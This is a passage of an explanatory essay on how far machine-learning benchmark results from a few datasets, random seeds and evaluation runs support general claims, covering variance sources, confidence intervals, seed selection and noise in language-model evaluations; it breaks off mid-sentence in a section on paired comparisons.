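# How Far Benchmark Results on a Few Datasets and Runs Support General Claims

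## What a benchmark result shows and what a general claim adds

In machine learning, a benchmark is a task with one or more test datasets and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models or methods. Most empirical papers depend on benchmarks. Their authors propose a method, test it against an older one on a handful of datasets, and report that theirs scored higher. Then, usually in the abstract, they make the broader claim that the method improves image recognition, translation, or reasoning. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, asks authors in its checklist to reflect on the scope of their claims if they tested on "a few datasets or with a few runs".

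### The parts of a result

MNIST, a benchmark from 1998, has all the usual parts. The task is to name the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image. The dataset holds 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, each labelled with the correct digit. The scoring rule, or metric, is the share of test images that a model gets wrong. Yann LeCun, one of the creators, kept a leaderboard (a public ranking by score) on a personal website. In February 1999 it listed a plain linear classifier with an error rate of 12.0% and the best neural network with 0.7%, according to the textbook chapter *Datasets* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. The linear classifier was a baseline, an older or simpler method that new methods are meant to beat.

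Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the score of a model $f$ on a test set $D$ as an average:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a test image, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and $\ell$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Seventy mistakes on 10,000 images give an error rate of 0.7%. The formula has terms for one trained model and one set of test images, but none for the method that produced the model or for images outside the set.

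A method is a procedure for producing a model, and a training run is one complete use of that procedure. Training usually starts from random internal values and takes the examples in random order. The random seed is the number used to generate these random choices, so changing it gives another equally legitimate training run. An evaluation run is one pass of the finished model through the test. A digit classifier normally gives the same answers on every pass, but a language model that picks its words partly by chance can get a question right on one pass and wrong on the next.

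### An invented paper

Suppose researchers compare a new method for training language models, A, with a baseline, B. They train one language model with each method on each of three datasets of reasoning questions, using three seeds each time, which makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 training runs. Averaged over the seeds, A leads B by 5 percentage points of accuracy on the first dataset and 2 on the second, and trails by 1 on the third. The mean lead is (5 + 2 − 1) / 3 = 2 points. The researchers write in the abstract that A "improves reasoning".

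Nobody can quarrel with the +2 as a description of those 18 runs on those questions. To accept the abstract, though, a reader has to believe a good deal more:

- that A would also have led with other seeds, so that the result is more than a lucky draw of three;
- that it would lead on other questions of the same kind as those in the test sets;
- that it would lead on other datasets, although it has already lost on one;
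- that it would help other models, larger or differently built, when the researchers trained only one;
- that what rose by two points is an ability called reasoning, and that the models did not simply learn some shortcut peculiar to these questions.

More experiments of the usual kind can show whether the lead holds for other seeds, questions, datasets and models. However many runs are done, showing that the questions test reasoning also takes an argument about what answering them requires. Freiesleben and Zezulka place this argument well along a chain of inferences that starts from the bare score.

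### Target populations, fixed factors and random factors

A claim's target population is the full set of cases it covers, which may be questions, datasets, runs or models. A claim that doesn't specify its target population can be too vague to be true or false. For example, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan say that the statement that the best accuracy for image classification is 95% has no truth value, because accuracy depends so heavily on the test images.

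For test questions the step from sample to population has a standard form. Freiesleben and Zezulka set the score $\hat{R}(f)$ beside the expected error,

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)],$$

which is the model's average error over all the cases that the source of the test set could have supplied. NIST, the US standards institute, draws the same line in *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). Its name for performance on the questions actually in the benchmark is benchmark accuracy, and for performance on the wider universe of similar questions, generalized accuracy. The second carries more uncertainty, since the benchmark's makers might have picked other questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy and not in generalized accuracy, with the same answers in hand.

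Statisticians call a condition a fixed factor if the claim is only about the values tested, and a random factor if those values stand for others that nobody tested. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni, in *The generalizability crisis* (2020), suggests telling them apart by imagining that somebody repeats the study and changes the condition. If the research question stays the same, the factor is random. In the Stroop experiment, for example, people respond more slowly when a colour word appears in ink of another colour. A repeat with new participants is still a Stroop experiment, so participants are a random factor, but replacing the colour words with a memory task makes it a different study, so the task is fixed.

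By this test, the seed in the invented paper is random and the choice between A and B is fixed. Whether the datasets are fixed or random depends on the claim. A firm that only ever handles the three kinds of document in the three datasets can treat them as fixed. For that firm, the −1 is a fact about the third kind, and the firm may well use B for those documents. For somebody who writes "improves reasoning", the three datasets represent all possible reasoning datasets, and the −1 suggests that A could also do worse than B on a fourth.

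Yarkoni's equation for the Stroop task, with datasets in the place of people, makes the difference exact:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X + u_k + w_k X + e$$

The score is $y$, and $X$ is 1 for method A and 0 for B. A's average lead over B is $\beta_1$. The term $u_k$ is how easy dataset $k$ is for both methods, $w_k$ is how far A's lead on that dataset departs from its average lead, and $e$ is the remaining noise. If we ignore the noise, the invented results give $\beta_1 = 2$ and departures of +3, 0 and −3. If the datasets are fixed, those departures describe only these three datasets. If they are random, the departures are a sample of how much the lead varies from one dataset to another, and the margin of error around the +2 has to include that variation.

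Leaving a source of variation out of an analysis can make its intervals far too narrow. Yarkoni simulated 20 Stroop experiments with the same true effect, each with 20 participants and 200 trials per participant. When the analysis ignored differences between participants, the 95% intervals were so narrow that most of the other experiments' estimates fell well outside any given experiment's interval. Psychologists rarely make this mistake with participants, but Yarkoni complains that they make it all the time with stimuli, tasks and research sites, over which they also mean to generalise. Machine-learning authors make much the same mistake when they compute an error bar from seeds alone and then make claims about reasoning.

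Some recent benchmark studies model datasets as random. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), a comparison of methods that predict the time until an event, treats the learning algorithm as a fixed effect and gives each dataset a random term. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) does the same for search models and adds a random term for each query within a dataset. In both studies, the dataset term corresponds to $u_k$, which captures how hard a dataset is for all methods. A model also needs $w_k$ to represent a lead that shrinks from +5 to −1 between datasets.

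The reliability of a benchmark ranking depends on what is being ranked. This is clearest with AI agents, which consist of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of particular model–scaffold pairs, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models, with scaffolds treated as a random factor. A leaderboard can therefore be an excellent guide to which finished system to buy even when it is a poor guide to which model is better.

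### "Can", "always" and "on average"

Yarkoni opens with an old joke in which an astronomer, a physicist and a mathematician see a black sheep from a train in Scotland. The astronomer says that Scottish sheep are black. The physicist corrects this to "some Scottish sheep". The mathematician says only that Scotland has at least one sheep, at least one side of which is black. All three make different kinds of claims from the same evidence.

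The claim "A can beat B" needs only one sound case. The +5 on the first dataset is enough if it is more than seed luck and B had a fair chance. Baselines often don't get that chance. Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 survey papers on evaluation across machine learning in *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021) and found weak baselines in one subfield after another. In information retrieval, a non-neural method from 2004 was still better than every neural approach developed through 2019. The wins over weaker baselines in those fifteen years therefore did not show that the neural approaches could beat the best older method.

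A single counterexample disproves the claim that A always beats B. The third dataset, where A scored one point lower, is a counterexample if the deficit would persist with other seeds and questions. No number of wins can prove the claim, since A might lose on the next dataset.

Most authors seem to mean that A is better "on average" or "usually", and both claims need a sample from a stated population. A can be better on average without usually being better. Leads of +9, −1 and −2 have the same mean of +2 as the invented results, yet A loses on two of the three datasets. The population cannot be all possible problems. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (Lones, 2021), a guide for academic researchers, cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which proves that no learning method is better than any other over every possible problem. Anyone who says that A is better on average must therefore mean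 some narrower set of problems, and until they name it, nobody can tell whether three datasets are a fair sample of it.

The phrase "improves reasoning" omits qualifiers such as "can" and "usually". Most readers will take it to mean "usually improves", and authors who are challenged can say they meant only "can improve". Yarkoni describes two ways to generalise from a finding. Fast generalisation assumes that the finding holds everywhere until contrary results arrive, while slow generalisation assumes that it holds only in conditions like those already tested until more varied experiments support a wider scope. The fast way has some merit, because a bold claim gives other people something to refute. But Yarkoni points out that when the refutation comes, researchers tend to conclude that the effect still holds everywhere except in the one setting where it failed.

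### How shared test sets became the standard of proof

Benchmarks appeared in the late 1950s, faded in the 1970s and came back in the late 1980s, according to Moritz Hardt's *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems). Funding had much to do with their return. By the mid-1980s funders were wary of artificial intelligence because its results had often fallen short of what was promised. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposed to restart funding for speech recognition, justified by stricter tests. This grew into the Common Task Framework. Raji, Bender and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), list its elements: public training data, competitors who all work on the same task, and a referee who scores their entries. A 2011 talk abstract from the AAAS,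 the American science association, describes the framework as having begun as "an attempt to ensure against fraud".

The early tests were small and had detailed rules. Pallett (1987), in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, specified 100 sentences for systems meant to understand any speaker, ten from each of ten people. The organisers had planned on 1,200 and cut the number, partly to save processing time. The scoring rules even covered hyphens, so HONG-KONG counted as one word and BERING STRAIT as two. Pallett forbade tuning a system on the test sentences but allowed so many exceptions that, as he conceded, such extensive use of the sentences "constitutes training on test material".

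This was enough for DARPA, which wanted to know which system handled this job better and whether it handled it better than before. The sentences came from a list of 2,200 written for one application, so the population was narrow and more or less known. Researchers soon used shared data to support broader claims. In 1987 a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began to offer a collection of datasets for experiments on learning methods. A year later, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan recall, Pat Langley wrote that success on several natural domains provides "evidence of generality". The invented abstract relies on the same inference, which treats datasets as a random factor, though hardly anyone had drawn them at random from any population. Raji and colleagues object that a framework for tightly scoped tasks cannot support claims about general abilities. Hardt accepts most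 of the criticisms of benchmarks but replies that benchmarks have still worked: in image classification, at least, the ranking of models on one dataset has largely held on others, even where the scores have not.

The record therefore doesn't justify dismissing the +2 or accepting "improves reasoning" without scrutiny. How well three datasets and three seeds support that claim has to be judged separately for the seeds, the questions, the datasets, the ability and the models, because a result can hold up on one and fail on another. The seeds are the easiest to check, since the researchers only need to run the same code again.

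## Random seeds and repeated training runs

If researchers run the same training program twice with different seeds, they usually get two models with different scores. This difference is due to chance, not the method. A lead over a baseline is therefore weak evidence that a method is better unless the lead is large compared with such differences. Their size depends on which parts of the process the researchers let vary.

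### What changes between training runs

Training a neural network involves many arbitrary choices. The program sets the initial weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at random and shuffles the examples. It may also crop or flip images at random, or switch off random parts of the network at each step. Before training, someone splits the data into training and test portions and searches for good hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each learning step. An equally competent person could have ended up with a different split and different settings.

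Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured these sources on two image analysis tasks, two language tasks and one immunology task. For each source, they trained 200 times, changing only the seed that controlled it. Drawing a new sample of the data for training and testing changed the scores most. New initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as a new order of examples. To measure the variance from hyperparameter search, they repeated the entire search 20 times with each of three methods. The resulting settings caused about as much variance on average as the initial weights did.

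Fixing every seed doesn't always remove the variation. Bouthillier and colleagues got different results with different models of graphics processor and different versions of the same software library. They could not make training exactly repeatable for one of the image tasks. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) reviews earlier work in which hardware and software effects alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and accuracy on a single class of images by up to 52.4%. It also describes an experiment in which Summers and Dinneen changed one weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent and got substantially different performance.

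### Why new initial weights are not enough

A common procedure is to tune the hyperparameters once, keep one data split, and average over a few sets of initial weights. All those runs share whatever luck there was in the split and the search. Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of an average over $k$ such runs as

$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

where $V$ is the variance of a single run's score and $\rho$ is the average correlation between runs that comes from what they share. More runs shrink the first term but not the second. With $\rho = 0.5$, the average of 100 runs has a variance of $0.505V$, slightly worse than the $0.5V$ from two fully independent runs.

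When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the initial weights, 100 runs were equivalent to about two independent ones on the task where this worked best. Varying the data split instead made them equivalent to between two and ten, depending on the task. Varying everything except the hyperparameter search made them equivalent to up to 100. Doing 100 runs this way, after a single search, took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours with a new search for every run.

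When repeated training runs share a data split and hyperparameter search, the spread among their results doesn't reflect how much results would vary with a different split or a new search, so an error bar computed from that spread will be too short.

### The interval around a two-point lead

Suppose that on the second dataset of the invented paper, method A's three runs score 71, 73 and 75, and baseline B's three runs score 70, 71 and 72. The means are 73 and 71, so A leads by 2 points. The standard deviations are $s_A = 2$ and $s_B = 1$.

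The standard error is how much the lead would typically vary if the researchers repeated the study with fresh seeds:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n} + \frac{s_B^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{4}{3} + \frac{1}{3}} \approx 1.29$$

For a large sample, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Three runs per method are too few to estimate the standard deviations precisely, so the researchers need a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution. Welch's t-interval, which allows the two methods to have different spreads, uses a multiplier of about 3.2 here, so the interval is 2 ± 4.2, or about −2 to +6.

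So A could be six points better than B on this dataset, or two points worse. A has the higher average, and its best run beats every run of B, but six runs are too few to show whether one method is better or the two are equally good. The interval also covers only variation between seeds, not chance effects from the data split or test questions that the runs share.

### How many runs are enough

Researchers can estimate in advance how many runs they need for each method:

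$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest true difference they want to detect, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size $\delta$.

In the example, the average of the two variances is (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5. To detect a lead of 2 points, the researchers need 15.68 × 2.5 / 4 = 9.8 runs per method, which rounds up to ten, instead of three. An exact calculation with the t distribution adds about one more run per method. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs, so detecting a lead of one point would take about 40 per method.

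The least reliable input is $\sigma$, which researchers usually estimate from the same few runs. If three runs have a standard deviation of 2, the 95% confidence interval for the true value is 1.0 to 12.6. Since $n$ depends on the square of $\sigma$, the values of $n$ at the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of nearly 150. A pilot study with three seeds can show that a plan is hopeless, but it can't give a precise estimate of how many runs would be enough.

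### What repeated runs revealed

The problem first became notorious in deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to collect rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test comparing them gave p = 0.0016.

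Both groups came from the same algorithm, so the difference between them was a false alarm. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and one striking split shows that such accidents happen but not how often. Still, many authors used fewer than five runs. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and so did their own paper.

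The choice of software also affected scores. Henderson and colleagues tested three published implementations of another algorithm, DDPG, on HalfCheetah with networks of the same size. The average scores were 4,198, 2,771 and 1,573. A researcher who used the third as a baseline could have reported a large improvement just by switching to the first.

Bouthillier and colleagues also estimated how often such comparisons go wrong, using the variances from their five tasks to simulate pairs of algorithms with known true differences. When they compared one run of each and declared a winner if the lead was as large as a typical published improvement, they got false alarms about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the improvements worth finding. Averaging 50 runs with the same threshold cut false alarms to below 5% but missed about 90% of those improvements, because the threshold wasn't adjusted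 for the smaller noise in an average.

They recommend estimating the probability that a run of A beats a run of B, with an interval around the estimate. If the whole interval lies above 0.5, the lead is more than noise, and if the interval also extends past 0.75, they count the lead as large enough to matter. In the simulations, this rule gave about 5% false alarms and missed about 30% of improvements. In the invented example, A wins seven of the nine possible pairings of runs, ties one and loses one, so the estimate is about 0.83, counting the tie as half a win. Three runs of each are too few to rule out 0.5.

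Atari 100k is a benchmark of 26 video games in which an algorithm gets only two to three hours of play per game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained five algorithms designed for the benchmark 100 times each on every game. Most research groups couldn't afford that many runs, and most earlier papers on the benchmark had used three or five. The team then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100 to see what a paper with fewer runs might have reported.

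Those papers usually reported the median score across the games. The common belief was that 20 or 30 runs were enough, but Agarwal and colleagues found that a reliable median required 50 to 100. Even with 100 runs in each set, the medians from two sets of runs of the same algorithm could differ by 20%. The median from a few runs was also biased. For the algorithm SPR, going from 5 to 100 runs shifted the expected median by 0.03, more than a third of its average lead of 0.08 over a competing algorithm.

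A better summary statistic reduces the number of runs needed. Agarwal and colleagues suggest the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarter of all the scores and averages the rest. It varied much less than the median, and its confidence intervals were about as reliable as they should be with ten runs per game, though still too narrow with three. On Procgen, a suite of 16 games, they found that many published improvements had only a 50–70% chance of beating the older algorithm on a randomly chosen game, and one had a 40–50% chance.

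### Noise in recent studies

The t interval assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed. Coakley and Gundersen tested this assumption with 186 experiments of 100 seeds each, on image classification and time-series forecasting. They examined 122 of the score distributions and classed 71 as non-normal. Of the 39 serious departures from normality, 37 were in forecasting. For image classification, the normal distribution was often a tolerable approximation.

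Forecasting models also had more unusually bad runs, averaging 2.8 in 100 compared with 1.0 for image models trained from scratch. A normal distribution would give about 0.35 by the same definition. At a rate of 2.8%, a researcher who trains three forecasting models has about a 92% chance of seeing no such run. Three seeds may therefore give a fair idea of average performance but miss the failures that matter to someone who can train the model only once.

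Tests that don't assume a normal distribution don't help much either. The usual choice is a rank test, which uses only the order of the scores. With three runs per method, the six scores can fall into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if every run of A beats every run of B, the two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. To reach the conventional 5% level with so few runs, a researcher has to rely on an assumption about the shape of the noise that three runs can't test.

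The amount of noise can also change during training. The gap between the best and worst of Coakley and Gundersen's 100 small image models fell from 11.0 percentage points after 10 passes through the data to 1.2 points after 200. But for Autoformer, a forecasting model, the gap roughly tripled between the first pass and the tenth. A $\sigma$ measured in short runs may therefore be badly wrong for the full-length runs reported in the paper.

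In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned existing language models to reason in Greek. They spent several weeks comparing training recipes and datasets by their scores on 1,000 Greek questions before checking how much scores varied between seeds. They then trained one configuration with three seeds and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

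The usual error bar for a test of this size, which reflects only the choice of questions, was ±3.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the training noise at roughly twice that. The comparison is rough because it sets the range of three runs beside a margin of error, and their 95% interval for $\sigma$ is 2.3 to 27.7 points. But the practical conclusion doesn't need a precise figure. With their estimate of $\sigma = 4.4$ and a stricter target of 90% power, they would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points, both more than they could run.

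The low score may reflect a breakdown in that run rather than ordinary variation between runs. The model failed to give its answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs, and its logic score also fell sharply. If about one run in three fails like this, an average describes neither the good runs nor the bad ones. Three runs are too few to tell whether runs occasionally break down or scores vary widely across a continuous range.

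The same models can vary little across seeds on one measure and widely on another. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, studied certified robustness, the share of test images for which a program can prove that no small change to the pixels would alter the model's answer. They trained ten small networks on the MNIST digits. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, while the certified share, at one size of pixel change, had a standard deviation of 28.9 points around a mean of 54.3. On a dataset of Mars photographs, where the task is to spot frost, the standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for the certified share.

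Le and Cao compare these figures with those from 11 papers on certified robustness, whose best improvements ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, all reported without confidence intervals. They conclude that such improvements are probably unconvincing. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because they trained their own networks in the ordinary way, while the 11 papers aimed to improve robustness, and models trained for robustness might vary much less. The comparison does show that readers can't tell from the 11 papers how uncertain those gains are, and that a tiny spread in accuracy is no reason to assume a tiny spread in robustness.

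### Reporting the best seed

When scores vary this much, training several models and reporting only the best can exaggerate the difference between methods. In the invented example, A's average is 2 points above B's average of 71, but A's best run, at 75, is 4 points above it. Comparing the best run of each gives a difference of 3 points (75 − 72), which is still larger than the difference in averages.

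The inflation grows with the number of attempts. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of several runs beats the method's true average by the following amounts, on average:

| Seeds tried | Excess of the best run | In points, if σ = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.5 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 3.6 |

The spread in the example is about 1.6 points. Suppose that A were no better than B, and that the researchers ran A ten times, kept the best run and compared it with a single run of B. They would report a lead of 2.5 points on average, more than the lead in the invented paper. *Let's Play Again* (2019) describes the selection of seeds as a multiple-comparisons problem, because every extra seed is another chance of an extreme result, and a reader who sees only the best run can't correct for the discarded ones.

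Giving both methods the same number of attempts doesn't quite fix this, because the method whose scores vary more will tend to have the higher maximum. If A and B had the same average score but standard deviations of 2 and 1 points, A's best score in ten runs would be about 1.5 points higher than B's, on average.

Selective reporting has distorted published comparisons. Henderson and colleagues complained that reinforcement learning papers often reported only the top few runs. Some authors also report the highest score a model reaches during training instead of its final score. CURL, one of the five Atari algorithms that Agarwal and colleagues tested, had outscored an older one, DER, under such a protocol. When they scored DER the same way, it scored far higher than CURL's published results, and DER also outperformed CURL in their 100 runs.

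A hospital or a space agency that uses only one model can reasonably train with ten seeds and pick the best result, provided that the model's advantage is not just luck with the test images. Le and Cao checked this by splitting their 100 test images into two halves and measuring whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. On MNIST, the correlations between the halves were 0.97 to 0.99. On the Mars photographs, they ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, depending on the size of the pixel change.

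With a correlation of 0.97, the best of ten models on the first half, which is about 1.5 standard deviations above average, should be almost as far above average on the second. With a correlation of 0.31, its expected advantage falls to about 0.5 standard deviations. The 0.31 estimate is based on only ten models, so it is compatible with any correlation from −0.4 to 0.8. The correlation may be even lower for plain accuracy. Le and Cao cite a 2023 study by Jordan that found a correlation of only 0.03 between test sets.

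The sound procedure is to choose the model on one set of data and report its score on another. Even then, the score describes only the chosen model, so it supports the claim that method A can produce a model this good. Someone who trains a new model with A should expect the average score across runs.

Researchers sometimes propose that everyone use the same fixed seed, which would stop people from picking seeds that give them good results. Agarwal and colleagues object that a given seed may suit one algorithm better than another, and that the results still wouldn't show what happens under other seeds. Fixing a seed is useful for finding bugs and repeating a run exactly. But "a single lucky seed is not evidence", as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, and repeating a lucky run with the same seed doesn't make the evidence stronger.

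### When three runs, or one, will do

The number of runs required depends on $\sigma^2/\delta^2$, so very few are needed when the effect is large and the measurement has little noise. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) provide a good example in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*. A standard language model uses the same internal computation to predict the next word and to store information for later words. They built a version that separates these two jobs and compared it with the standard design at five sizes, from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Training is expensive at these sizes, and each main result comes from a single run.

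To test how much this mattered, they trained the second-smallest size with three seeds for each design, varying both the initial weights and the order of the data. They measured loss on unseen text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. The new design's loss was 0.0495 lower than the standard design's (p = 0.0004). It was also 0.0153 and 0.0161 lower than the losses of two control designs that had extra computation or memory but no separation (p about 0.002 for each). These p-values are one-sided and assume a normal distribution, but the gaps are so large that this hardly matters.

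The reported test statistic for the 0.0153 gap implies a standard deviation between runs of only about 0.003, so even this smallest gap is more than five standard deviations. In the invented paper, A's lead is about 1.3 standard deviations. For a gap of five standard deviations, the formula gives less than one run per method. The main reason to do three is to check that the noise really is that small.

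Monea and colleagues repeated training runs at only one model size, with half the usual amount of training data, so they have to assume that the noise is similarly small elsewhere. They also report that the new design raises accuracy on downstream benchmarks by 2 to 3 points, but they did no repeated runs for that measure. The gain appeared at all five model sizes, which would happen only about 3% of the time if each result were a coin toss. This is decent evidence of a gain, but it is weaker than the evidence on loss and less informative about the size of the gain.

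One run can be enough when a measure has fixed limits and an intervention moves it from one end of its range to the other. Before fine-tuning, none of the 1,000 reasoning texts that Kirouane and Petrocheilos examined was in Greek. Afterwards, every model they trained reasoned in Greek on at least 97% of questions, and the typical text was entirely Greek with all three seeds. Training noise could not plausibly produce such a large change. Fixed limits alone are not enough, though, because a percentage can still vary widely between seeds. The share of answers in the wrong form ranged from 3% to 41% over the same three seeds. Small differences between training recipes also can't be detected with a measure that is already at its maximum.

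Extra training runs are also irrelevant when the claim is about one finished model rather than the method that produced it. Bouthillier and colleagues note that a customer who buys access to a model has no control over its training, so the test data is the only source of variation left in their framework. If the model's answers vary from one evaluation run to the next, repeating the evaluation matters too.

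## Test questions and repeated evaluation runs

Even without retraining, a language model's test score depends on chance, both in how the model answers and in which questions the test's makers picked. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first prediction noise and the second data noise. Running the same test again reveals only the prediction noise.

Suppose a model gets 350 of 500 questions right, a score of 70%. For a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions, the standard error is

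$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.0205$$

or about 2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 66% to 74%. If the model answered each question once, this figure already includes both kinds of noise. To reduce it, a researcher needs to know how much comes from each.

### Splitting the noise

The law of total variance separates the two:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

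Here $A$ is the score on one question (1 if right, 0 if wrong), $x$ is the question, and $\epsilon$ is the randomness in the model's answer. The first term on the right, the question variance, measures how much the model's chance of success differs from question to question. The second, the answer variance, measures how unpredictable the model's score is on a given question, averaged over all questions.

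Imagine that the model always gets 250 of the 500 questions right, always gets 50 wrong, and gets each of the other 200 right half the time. Its expected score is 70%. A coin toss has a variance of 0.25, and 40% of the questions are coin tosses, so the answer variance is 0.10. The chances of success are 1, 0 and 0.5, around a mean of 0.7, so the question variance is

$$0.5 \times 0.3^2 + 0.1 \times 0.7^2 + 0.4 \times 0.2^2 = 0.11$$

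The two variances sum to 0.21, which equals 0.7 × 0.3. Dividing each by 500 and taking the square root gives standard errors of 1.4 points for answer noise and 1.5 points for question noise. The total standard error is 2.05 points rather than 2.9, the sum of the two, because it comes from adding the variances.

Asking every question $K$ times and averaging divides the answer variance by $K$ but does not change the question variance. With ten answers per question, the standard error falls from 2.05 points to 1.55. Collecting the same number of answers by asking ten times as many questions once each would reduce it to 0.65. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a test where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. A second answer per question removes a third of the variance and four answers remove half, but no number of answers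 can remove more than two thirds. Miller also warns against treating repeated answers as extra questions, because ten answers to each of 500 questions are still a sample of 500 questions.

Miller explains that lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, can increase the question variance while it reduces the answer variance. On a true/false version of the same test, the question variance is 1/12 and the answer variance 1/6. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so it is certain to get each question either right or wrong. The answer variance disappears, but the question variance rises to 1/4, the same as the old total, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it. Wang observed the same shift on CRUXEval, a test of code understanding. Most of the noise came from the questions at a temperature of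 0.2 and from the answers at 0.8, while the total hardly changed. Changing the temperature can also change the expected score, in which case the researcher is measuring something else.

Researchers often estimate answer noise by running the whole test a few times and taking the standard deviation of the total scores, which discards information about individual questions. In a simulation with 100 questions and five answers to each, Wang instead calculated the variance for each question and then averaged. The variance of this estimate was about 500 times smaller than that of the estimate from the five totals. Wang's method needs no extra runs if researchers have saved the result for each question.

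### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Question noise affects generalized accuracy, which covers similar questions outside the benchmark, but not benchmark accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) formally defines both terms. Wang gives the example of a driving theory exam with a published list of questions, where only benchmark accuracy matters.

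In the invented test, the standard error is 1.4 points for benchmark accuracy and 2.05 for generalized accuracy. The usual formula gives too wide an interval for a claim about only those 500 questions, while the spread across a few reruns gives too narrow an interval for a claim about similar questions. Wang criticises the makers of Terminal-Bench, an agent benchmark with fewer than 100 tasks, for the second mistake.

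Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that contains both fixed and random factors. A simple version for a set of right-or-wrong answers is

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m + b_i, \qquad b_i \sim N(0, \tau^2)$$

where $p_{mi}$ is the chance that model $m$ gets question $i$ right, $\theta_m$ reflects the model's ability, and $b_i$ is how easy the question is. The models are a fixed factor. The questions are a random factor, and $\tau$ describes how much they vary in difficulty. Averaging $p_{mi}$ over the whole distribution of $b_i$, including questions nobody wrote, gives generalized accuracy.

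NIST tested this approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). It reports that on GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave nearly the same estimates of generalized accuracy as a plain average, but with narrower intervals. The usual intervals were valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy.

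The simple version of the statistical model above assumes that question difficulty follows a bell curve and that a question that is hard for one AI model is hard for all of them. If a benchmark violates those assumptions, the narrower interval may be wrong. Evaluators can check some of the statistical model's assumptions, which Keller and colleagues count as an advantage. The difficulty estimates are also useful in themselves. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 AI models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the models found the questions.

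The statistical model also separates the variance between questions from the variance between repeated answers to the same question. Some of the tested models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. The logic questions were closer in difficulty, and the answers to each one varied more. Repeated answers would therefore help more on the logic task, despite the similar averages.

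### Comparing two models on the same questions

Most papers report a difference between models, and here the researcher can remove much of the question noise. If two models take the same test, an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores. A paired comparison subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question, and the variance of those differences is

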